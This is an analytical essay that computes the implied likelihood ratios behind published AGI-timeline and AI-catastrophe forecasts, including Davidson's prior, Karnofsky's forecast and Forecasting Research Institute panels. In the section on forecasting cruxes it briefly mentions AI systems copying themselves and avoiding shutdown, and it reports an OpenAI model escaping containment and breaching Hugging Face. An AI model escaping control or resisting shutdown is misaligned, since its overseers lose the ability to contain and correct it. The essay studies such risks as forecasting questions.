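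Suppose a discovery is eight times as probable if AGI arrives at any time this century as if it arrives later or never. Its likelihood ratio for AGI by 2100 is 8. For AGI by 2060 the ratio is only 5.1, because the alternative now includes arrival between 2060 and 2100, which the discovery also supports. For AGI by 2036 it is 4.2. Starting from Davidson's prior, this discovery would give probabilities of 27% by 2036, 43% by 2060 and 67% by 2100. Karnofsky gives the same probability for 2100 but only a little over 10% for 2036, so his evidence must favour some parts of the century over others.

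### What the evidence must show about each period

Dividing both forecasts into periods shows which periods the evidence has to favour. Subtracting each probability from the next gives the chance that AGI arrives between those two dates. The table uses 10% for "over 10%" and two thirds for "about two thirds".

| When AGI arrives | Prior | Karnofsky | Posterior ÷ prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.25 |
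| 2036–2060 | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| 2060–2100 | 7% | 16.7% | 2.4 |
| Later or never | 80% | 33.3% | 0.42 |

By Bayes' theorem, each number in the last column equals P(E given that period)/P(E). P(E) is the same in every row, so it cancels when we divide one row by another. The evidence must be about 19 times (8/0.42) as probable if AGI arrives between 2036 and 2060 as if it arrives after 2100 or never, 6.4 times as probable as if it arrives by 2036, and 3.4 times as probable as if it arrives between 2060 and 2100.

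We can recover the ratios for whole horizons from these figures. For 2060, the average of the first two rows, weighted by the prior, is (8% × 1.25 + 5% × 8)/13%, or 3.8. The same average for the last two rows is 0.57. Dividing 3.8 by 0.57 gives 6.7 again. This moderate ratio combines a period that the evidence barely supports (1.25) with one that it strongly supports (8).

The 5% prior for 2036 to 2060 is the difference between two rounded figures, so its unrounded value could be anywhere from 4% to 6%, and the ratio of 8 could be between about 7 and 10.

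### Does Karnofsky's evidence favour 2036 to 2060 that strongly?

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* lists two sources that give their own probabilities, a survey of AI researchers and the "biological anchors" model by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. The model estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI model as large as a human brain and when someone could afford it. Comparing both sets of probabilities with Davidson's prior shows how closely Karnofsky follows the two sources. The biological anchors model has a median of 2055, and interpolation gives 53% for 2060.

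| When AGI arrives | Survey ÷ prior | Biological anchors ÷ prior | Karnofsky ÷ prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2036–2060 | 6 | 8.7 | 8 |
| 2060–2100 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Later or never | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Karnofsky's forecast looks much like a blend of the two, with a little more doubt about this century as a whole. He seems to have used Davidson's prior to check the result rather than as a starting point. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks him to explain how he got from his sources to his forecast and how much weight he gave each one. Without that explanation, the ratios show how much evidence someone starting from Davidson's prior would need to agree with Karnofsky, but not how he reasoned.

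He favors 2036 to 2060 over the following 40 years more strongly than either source supports. His ratio between the two periods is 3.4, compared with 2.1 for the survey and 2.3 for biological anchors. The difference could be due to rounding, though. If "about 50%" meant 45%, his ratio would also be 2.3.

The preference over the years before 2036 is easier to defend. Davidson says the prior's near-term probabilities are too high because the model doesn't account for how far AI systems were from AGI at the time. In 2021 no system could run a company or conduct scientific research, which was a good reason to move some probability from the next few years to later decades.

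The hardest number to justify is the likelihood ratio of 19 for 2036 to 2060 over "later or never". It requires that evidence as persuasive as Karnofsky's would have turned up by 2021 in at most about 5% of cases where AGI is more than 80 years away or impossible. A survey can't establish this alone, because researchers could easily be too optimistic in such cases, as they have been before. Karnofsky cites a review of past forecasts that places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, about a quarter of the field's first 65 years. If a quarter of those cases would produce a survey like this one, the survey's likelihood ratio is at most 4, and the other evidence has to supply a factor of about 5. One wave of optimism is too little to establish that rate, but Karnofsky also notes that differently phrased questions produced much later dates and that the researchers didn't seem to be thinking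 very hard.

The remaining factor of 5 has to come mostly from biological anchors and economic history. One of the economic reports projects the long-run acceleration of growth forward and gets explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, which is roughly the right period. But the historical record would show the same acceleration even if AGI were centuries away. The price of computing would also have fallen in much the same way even if AGI needed some unknown insight that computing can't replace. Both trends support AGI by 2060 only if they are actually linked to AGI.

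Someone who starts from Davidson's 8% and then updates fully on biological anchors also counts some of the same information twice. In Davidson's central estimate, 25 of the 30 percentage points of weight on computing go to methods that use biological estimates, including Cotra's estimate of the computation done by evolution. Moving the weight on computing to the other two definitions would lower the prior for 2036 to about 5% and raise Karnofsky's ratio from 1.3 to about 2.

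The sources aren't independent of each other either. According to the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's summary are Open Philanthropy's work. Karnofsky acknowledges this and points out that outside experts reviewed most of the reports.

A reader who finds the evidence only half as strong can adjust the forecast by halving the three likelihood ratios against "later or never", which puts the probability of AGI at 7.5% by 2036, 38% by 2060 and 50% by 2100. The evidence would have to be much weaker than that to make AGI this century a remote possibility.

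### How much depends on Davidson's prior?

Davidson's range of priors changes the ratio for 2036 more than any reasonable dispute about the evidence. A forecast of 10% implies a ratio of 11 in favour of AGI by 2036 if the prior is 1%, but a ratio of about 2 against it if the prior is 18%, so the range leaves open even whether the evidence favours AGI by that date. Davidson calls both ends of the range quite extreme, since each combines several cautious or several aggressive assumptions, but he considers them reasonable limits.

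The comparison between periods is more stable.

| When AGI arrives | Ratio with low prior | Ratio with central prior | Ratio with high prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 2036–2060 | 20 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 2060–2100 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Later or never | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Under all three priors, the evidence has to favour 2036 to 2060 the most and "later or never" the least. The ratio between those two rows falls from 57 with the low prior to 11 with the high one. So someone can be unsure whether Karnofsky's evidence raises or lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 but still sure that it has to point strongly to the middle of the century.

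The academics who reviewed Davidson's report questioned the prior itself. He responds at length to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who objected to its assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, sometimes in a fixed order. When he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, the annual probabilities after roughly 50 years were within a factor of about two of the simple model's.

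That agreement depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. Suppose we knew that three independent problems were still unsolved after 64 years of work on each. Laplace's rule gives each problem a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance of solving all three is only 0.8%. The effect is proportionally smaller over a century, with the probability falling from 61% to 22%. Davidson deliberately leaves out such knowledge, so a sceptic who has it should count it as evidence. But these reductions depend mostly on the assumption of independence, and a method that solves one problem in AI often helps with others.

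Reviewers also suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Anyone who puts AGI in that class would choose a much lower first-trial probability. A value of 1/1,000 gives 1.5% by 2036 in the calendar-year version, instead of 4.2%. The record of failure adds little to this pessimism, since 64 failures lower an annual chance of 1/1,000 only to about 1/1,063. Davidson concludes that a probability well below 5% requires either an initial belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years or evidence the model excludes.

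*Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), by the economist Robin Hanson, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. Scattered assumptions make an implied ratio harder to calculate. The weight on biological estimates, for instance, is easy to miss because Davidson gives the full breakdown only in an appendix. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the prior as a useful check on detailed AI forecasts, which may share the same errors. The calendar-year version of the prior is useful in this way, but the version based on computing is much less so.

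### A forecast of 0.4% needs strong evidence too

A very low forecast can require stronger evidence than a high one. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a probability of 0.4%. Davidson's prior for 2043, interpolated between 8% in 2036 and 13% in 2060, is about 9.5%. Going from 9.5% to 0.4% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1/26. That is much stronger evidence than Karnofsky needs for a 50% chance by 2060, where the ratio is 6.7.

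Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They list ten things that must happen and estimate the probability of each, given the ones before it.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
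| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognise that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They argue that the steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and they say they raised some probabilities to reflect a world already on course for it. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than ours does.

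Part of the gap between 9.5% and 0.4% comes from different definitions of AGI. Davidson's AGI only has to exist and do cognitive work at human cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, and companies must already have deployed it on a large scale. Removing the steps for robots and for mass production of chips and power raises their estimate to about 1.4% and changes the implied ratio to 1/7.

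The running cost accounts for much of the rest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second, and that hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient within 15 years. Davidson's biological calculations use an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, whose median of 10^15 operations a second is at least 100,000 times lower. A reader who prefers Carlsmith's figure might raise the probability of the third step from 16% to, say, 60%. If they also removed the two steps above, the estimate would be 5.4% and the ratio only about 1/1.8, which is weak evidence.

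The other steps add less evidence than their low probabilities suggest. An implied ratio of 1/26 means that evidence this discouraging would have appeared by 2023 in at most 4% of the cases where transformative AGI arrives by 2043. But in most cases where it arrives by then, robots would probably still have been clumsy and the right algorithms unknown in 2023, with 20 years to go.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't say they started from Davidson's prior, so 1/26 doesn't measure the strength of their own evidence. The contest's judges had published probabilities from about 10% to 45%. From a prior of 9.5%, even the highest of these implies a ratio of only 7.8, so by this measure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are further from the prior than any of the judges.

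### What do the panel's timelines imply in 2026?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

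Multiplying the experts' 80% by the conditional probabilities gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, although a product of medians needn't match any one expert's view. Each period between these dates then has a probability of about 20%, which leaves about 40% for "later or never".

We need to update Davidson's prior for the years that have passed without AGI. The fall from 8% to 4.6% for 2036 implies that the original probability of AGI in the five years to 2025 was about 3.6%. To remove those years, we subtract 3.6 percentage points from the prior for each later date and divide by the remaining 96.4%. The prior for 2100 falls from 20% to 17%, an implied likelihood ratio of 0.82, compared with 0.55 for 2036. Five years without AGI are stronger evidence against AGI by 2036 than by 2100 because they make up nearly a third of the original period to 2036.

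Epoch AI reads about 11% by 2050 from Davidson's original curve, and interpolation supplies the other dates.

| When AGI arrives | Prior, given no AGI by 2025 | Panel's experts | Posterior ÷ prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 5.3% | 20% | 3.8 |
| 2039–2050 | 2.4% | 20% | 8.2 |
| 2050–2065 | 3.0% | 20% | 6.7 |
| 2065–2100 | 6.4% | 20% | 3.1 |
| Later or never | 83% | 20% | 0.24 |

The evidence has to be about 34 times as probable if AGI arrives between 2039 and 2050 as if it arrives after 2100 or never. For AGI at any time by 2100, the implied ratio is 19.5, or 16 if we forget to update the prior. Davidson's prior excludes all evidence about AI's abilities since 1956, so these ratios measure the strength of all that evidence, not just what people learned from the latest models.

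They are also higher than Karnofsky's ratio of 8 for 2100, but the two events differ too much for a direct comparison. The panel's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and may cost up to five times as much as human labour. Davidson's must perform virtually every cognitive task at no more than human cost. The panel's definition is easier to meet in most respects, so it should have a higher prior. If that prior were 34% by 2100 instead of 17%, the implied ratio would be about 8. Davidson warns that his method can't reliably account for small changes in the definition, so his model can't be used to tell whether doubling the prior is too much or too little.

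The panel's question also depends on a vote. AGI could exist for years before most panellists agree that it does, or they could agree too early. Davidson's prior is about AGI itself, so a forecaster who expects a long argument over whether AGI exists would predict a later date for the panel's event, even with the same evidence about AI.

The updated prior still relies on the growth in researchers and computing that Davidson expected in 2021. If either has grown faster, more trials have already failed, which lowers the estimated chance that each trial succeeds. But more trials will also take place each year. A proper update would rerun the model with the actual figures.

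The experts' forecasts may already be out of date. The same survey asked about a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Success at software tasks is only one part of the panel's definition of AGI, but a forecaster who expects AGI sooner because of such results needs stronger evidence for the period before 2039, even if their probability for the whole century stays at 80%.

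## What do forecasting panels' estimates of AI catastrophe imply?

Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive can still differ by a factor of hundreds in how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed forecasters about catastrophe several times since 2022. Its headline figures don't come with a prior like Davidson's, but a reader can compare groups of forecasters, scenarios or years by dividing one set of odds by another. Only the comparison between scenarios gives the likelihood ratio of a specified piece of evidence. The other two also reflect differences between people.

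### A 208-fold gap between two groups

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

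The forecasters were asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Implied likelihood ratio of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
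| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Concerned odds ÷ sceptical odds | 333 | 208 | – |

Moving the median sceptic to the median concerned forecast would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 at the start and 208 at the end. On Turing and Good's scale, the gap between the groups shrank from 25 decibans to 23 over eight weeks of discussion. The convergence looks larger in percentage points, where the gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median forecast fell.

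Even this small movement wasn't all due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

After the institute's 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the participants hadn't had long enough to absorb the arguments about extinction. The 2023 project was a fair test of this idea, and Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against it. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the groups still disagreed.

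### How much of the gap is about evidence?

The figure of 208 isn't the implied likelihood ratio of anyone's evidence, because the two forecasts come from different people. It combines two disagreements:

ratio of final odds = ratio of prior odds × ratio of likelihood ratios

The published medians fit two explanations equally well. If both groups started from 1%, the concerned group must have read the evidence as 25 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, and the sceptics as about 8 to 1 against. If both groups instead read the evidence as 5 to 1 in favour, the concerned group's prior must have been 4.8% and the sceptics' 0.024%.

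Rosenberg and colleagues found signs that the two groups disagreed about both priors and the strength of evidence. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. These different reference classes lead to different priors. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which is a disagreement about the strength of evidence.

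People often say such disputes are about the burden of proof. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argues that the burden falls on the concerned group, because it predicts a catastrophe unlike anything that has happened before. The commenter adds that this may explain why the group relies on long theoretical arguments. Another commenter replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign.

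A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence of 208 to 1 in favour of catastrophe to reach 20%, and a concerned participant at 20% would need equally strong evidence against it to reach 0.12%. To place the burden of proof on only one side, we would first have to decide which prior is right, and that is much of what the two sides disagree about.

### The gap isn't about whether powerful AI will arrive

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If AI must be this powerful to cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by its probability of powerful AI gives the risk once such AI exists. The result is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, an odds ratio of about 220. Removing the disagreement about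 whether powerful AI will arrive therefore doesn't reduce the gap.

The two groups disagreed far more about what happens next. When asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics a median of 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that people would still have to do a long tail of tasks.

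The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy in that time. The odds ratio is only 1.6, down from 208 for the 2100 forecasts. This question has a longer horizon and also counts milder outcomes, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall. Several sceptics described their own figures as worryingly high, so their forecasts for 2100 shouldn't be taken to mean that they considered AI harmless.

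### Which short-term questions would change their minds?

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by about 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said they would take a real demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress went by without such a demonstration.

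Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

One question is almost bound to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts only slightly on average, even if the question matters. Each person's forecasts for "yes" and "no", weighted by the chance they give to each answer, must average out to their present forecast. A question can therefore narrow the gap on average only if the two people give "yes" different chances, and experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

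A particular answer can matter much more than the average. For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary participants. Dividing the odds after an answer by the odds before it gives that answer's likelihood ratio.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
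|---|---|---|
| Present forecast of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Forecast if no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Likelihood ratio of a no | 1.3 | 0.41 |

The two columns cover different questions. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI safe, so a "yes" might be good news. The sceptics' best cruxes were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Many results that would change one group's forecasts would therefore have little effect on the other's.

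A ratio of 3.5 is fairly strong for a single result, but a sceptic would need between four and five independent results of that strength to multiply their odds by 208. The results probably wouldn't be independent, because METR is more likely to catch an AI seeking power in a world where AI can write and deploy other AI systems. The study didn't measure how closely the participants thought such events were linked.

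Most of the questions run until 2030, and none of the main ones appears to have a formal answer yet. The METR question has come closest to being resolved. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its containment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sceptics asked for this kind of real-world demonstration, although escaping from a test and breaking into another company's systems differs from self-copying or resisting shutdown. If the median sceptic gave the incident the full ratio of 3.5, their forecast would rise from 0.12% to 0.41%. The odds implied by the concerned group's 20% forecast would still be about 60 times higher.

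### Conditional forecasts give the likelihood ratio in advance

Most implied ratios describe evidence that the forecaster has already seen. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, lets us calculate the ratio before the evidence exists.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of AI catastrophe from the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists considered two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 after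 slow progress and 10% after rapid progress.

To see what these figures imply, write C for the catastrophe, R for rapid progress and S for slow progress. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives

odds of C given R = odds of C × P(R given C) / P(R given not-C)

odds of C given S = odds of C × P(S given C) / P(S given not-C)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the present odds of C. The left side becomes the ratio of the two conditional forecasts in odds, (0.10/0.90)/(0.02/0.98), or about 5.4. The right side becomes the likelihood ratio of rapid progress divided by that of slow progress. The median forecasts therefore imply that the likelihood ratio in favour of catastrophe is about 5.4 times as large for rapid progress as for slow progress, whatever the present probability of catastrophe.

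Calculating the likelihood ratio of rapid progress alone also requires the experts' present forecasts, made without assuming any scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the medians of these forecasts, which complete the table.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress | Ratio for slow | Ratio for rapid | Rapid compared with slow |
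|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.27 | 3.4 | 12.6 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.49 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 0.39 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twice as large. This makes sense, because an AI that is still only an assistant in 2030 would have had little chance to kill a tenth of humanity by then, but would have another 70 years to improve before 2100.

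Suppose an expert gives rapid progress before 2030 a 25% chance. The probability of rapid progress followed by catastrophe is then 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5%, which is half of the 5% chance of catastrophe. By the expert's estimates, rapid progress therefore occurs in 50% of the futures with a catastrophe and 24% of the futures without one. Dividing 50% by 24% gives the likelihood ratio of 2.1 for 2100.

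The forecasts can also be checked against each other. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the forecast without a scenario would be the average of the two scenario forecasts, weighted by each scenario's probability. The probability of rapid progress would have to be 24% to fit the forecasts for 2030, 25% to fit those for 2050 and 38% to fit those for 2100. These should be equal, since the scenarios are always about progress by 2030. But medians from different questions don't have to fit together exactly, and progress could also fall between slow and rapid, so the mismatch isn't worrying.

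A ratio stated in advance can't be adjusted to suit a conclusion the forecaster reaches later. If progress turns out to be rapid and an expert who gave these forecasts still says 5% in 2031, we can ask what cancelled the expected update. There may be a good answer, because by then the expert will also know much else, including how governments responded and whether any AI systems escaped control. Even without such news, reaching 2031 without a catastrophe would lower the forecast from 10% to 9.1%, because the 10% included a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

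The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm faster progress would cause. Rapid progress might be more likely where governments regulate AI lightly, and the light regulation could cause some of the extra risk. The panellists did write that faster progress adds risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some of them also expected smaller disasters to bring protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

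AI systems now make conditional forecasts of catastrophe too. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models on the institute's dashboard was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The models also predicted the highest score any AI would have in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, the forecast of catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.42, and the likelihood ratio is also 1.42. This should be lower than the experts' 3.4 for rapid progress, and it is, because a somewhat high score is much weaker evidence than AI that can match the best humans at everything.

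There is reason for some caution about these machine estimates. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also vary from 1.5% to 7.5%, a ratio of 5.3 in odds, so the choice of model matters about as much as the experts think rapid rather than slow progress would.

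### What changed between 2022 and 2026?

An earlier forecast can serve as the prior for a later one. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave their probabilities before ChatGPT existed, and second-hand reports of the 2026 panel survey give superforecasters' later medians. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds should show how much nearly four years of news about AI has changed their view of the danger.

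| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 (as reported) | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 1.2 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 1.13 |

The figures in the 2026 column are probably for the version of the question without a scenario, since the reports don't mention one. The institute's own announcements don't confirm this, and they give the experts' medians for this question but not the superforecasters'. If the forecasts were conditional on slow or rapid progress, the comparison would be meaningless.

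The 2022 and 2026 questions seem to concern nearly the same event. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* describes the 2022 event as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which is almost exactly the 2026 threshold. Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimates. Axios reports on a survey in which 272 experts put the chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities, or causing harm that could kill millions, at one in five over the next five years. Those odds are 83 times the odds implied by the panel experts' 0.3% for 2030, but AI could gain such capabilities without killing anyone.

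A bigger problem is that the tournament and the panel are separate projects, so their medians may come from different superforecasters. The experts' forecasts show how misleading such a comparison can be. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert in 2022 gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. In 2026, the panel's median expert gave 10%. The implied likelihood ratio is 0.44, which would mean that the news since 2022 had been reassuring. A likelier explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of expert. The 2022 group included specialists in nuclear war and biological threats, and about 42% of its members had attended an effective altruism meetup. If a change of experts can halve the odds, a change of superforecasters could easily produce or hide a ratio of 1.13.

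The ratio of 10 for 2030 is probably the least reliable figure in the table. People who think a risk is tiny may choose 0.01% or 0.1% without meaning either number precisely. In a separate survey of the public during the tournament, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. The change in format alone therefore produced an implied ratio of about a million, without any new evidence. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, but added that researchers had hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities.

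The forecasts for 2030 also cover different lengths of time, about eight years for the 2022 forecast and less than five for the 2026 forecast. If the original 0.01% probability was spread evenly over the period, about 0.006% remained by June 2026, and the ratio is closer to 18. This correction is negligible for 2050 and 2100.

### Should four years of AI progress count for so little?

Between 2022 and 2026, AI went from surprising people with fluent text to winning olympiad gold and breaking into other companies' computers. Yet the implied likelihood ratio for 2100 is only 1.13. On Jeffreys's scale, a ratio that small is "not worth more than a bare mention". On Good's scale, it is about half a deciban, which is less than he thought a person could notice.

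One explanation is that better AI is only weak evidence of catastrophe. Forecasters who already expected powerful AI by 2100, as the sceptics in the 2023 project did, learn little about the century as a whole when it seems to be arriving on time or early. The project's participants found that progress in many AI capabilities wasn't a strong crux. Superforecasters also seem to take the risk of serious harm from AI seriously. In the 2026 survey they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%, but they doubt that such harm would grow into the death of a tenth of humanity.

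The overall ratio could also be small because strong pieces of good and bad news largely cancelled out. If better AI multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 3 and greater attention to safety divided them by 2.65, the overall ratio would be 1.13. Three of the concerned participants did give public and political attention as their reason for lowering their forecasts in 2023.

The other explanation is that the superforecasters have updated too little. Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did, and that someone who expected AI company leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. In the laboratory experiments with cards and poker chips, people also inferred too little from strong evidence. And few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the institute paid for persuasive arguments.

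Splitting the forecasts into periods gives some support to this second explanation.

| When the catastrophe happens | 2022 | 2026 (as reported) | Later ÷ earlier probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 2030–2050 | 0.72% | 0.78% | 1.08 |
| 2050–2100 | 1.40% | 1.52% | 1.09 |
| Not by 2100 | 97.87% | 97.60% | 0.997 |

The superforecasters' risk estimates for the two later periods rose by almost the same proportion. If they had come to expect powerful AI sooner, some of the risk should have moved from the second half of the century to the years before 2050. Either they didn't expect powerful AI much sooner than they had in 2022, or they didn't adjust their catastrophe forecasts to match.

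Forecasters' conditional answers also imply that AI capabilities are relevant to the risk of catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of extinction from AI when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The panel's experts gave odds of catastrophe 5.4 times higher after rapid progress than after slow progress.

We can use the experts' conditional forecasts to work out how much someone's view of AI progress would have to change to produce the small rise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid by 2030, and 2% if it isn't. If they gave rapid progress a 1% chance in 2022, their overall forecast would have been 2.08%, close to the superforecasters' actual median. To reach 2.4% in 2026, they would only have to raise the chance of rapid progress to 5%. If they now gave it a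 25% chance, their forecast should be 4%, an implied likelihood ratio of about 2 since 2022.

Whether 1.13 is too low depends largely on how likely the superforecasters now think rapid progress is, and on whether they agree with the experts about how dangerous it would be. A superforecaster who gives rapid progress a 5% chance may be underestimating AI, but their forecast of catastrophe follows from that belief. If they give it a 25% chance and still put catastrophe at 2.4%, they would need to explain what good news offset the added risk, or why they think rapid progress is less dangerous than the experts do.

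Some under-updating seems likely to me given the superforecasters' record on AI progress, but medians from two different groups can't establish it. That would require asking the same people the same questions twice. The Forecasting Research Institute has started to do this. The panel's eighth wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating the catastrophe question, along with each panellist's probability of rapid progress, would show whether people who revise their forecasts of AI progress also revise their estimates of the danger.

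## What does the calculation show when a forecaster publishes every factor?

Forecasting panels publish medians, which don't show how any one person reached an answer. Someone who publishes a prior, every adjustment to it and a final figure lets readers check each step. Few people do this, but Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, did. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or ruins its future.)

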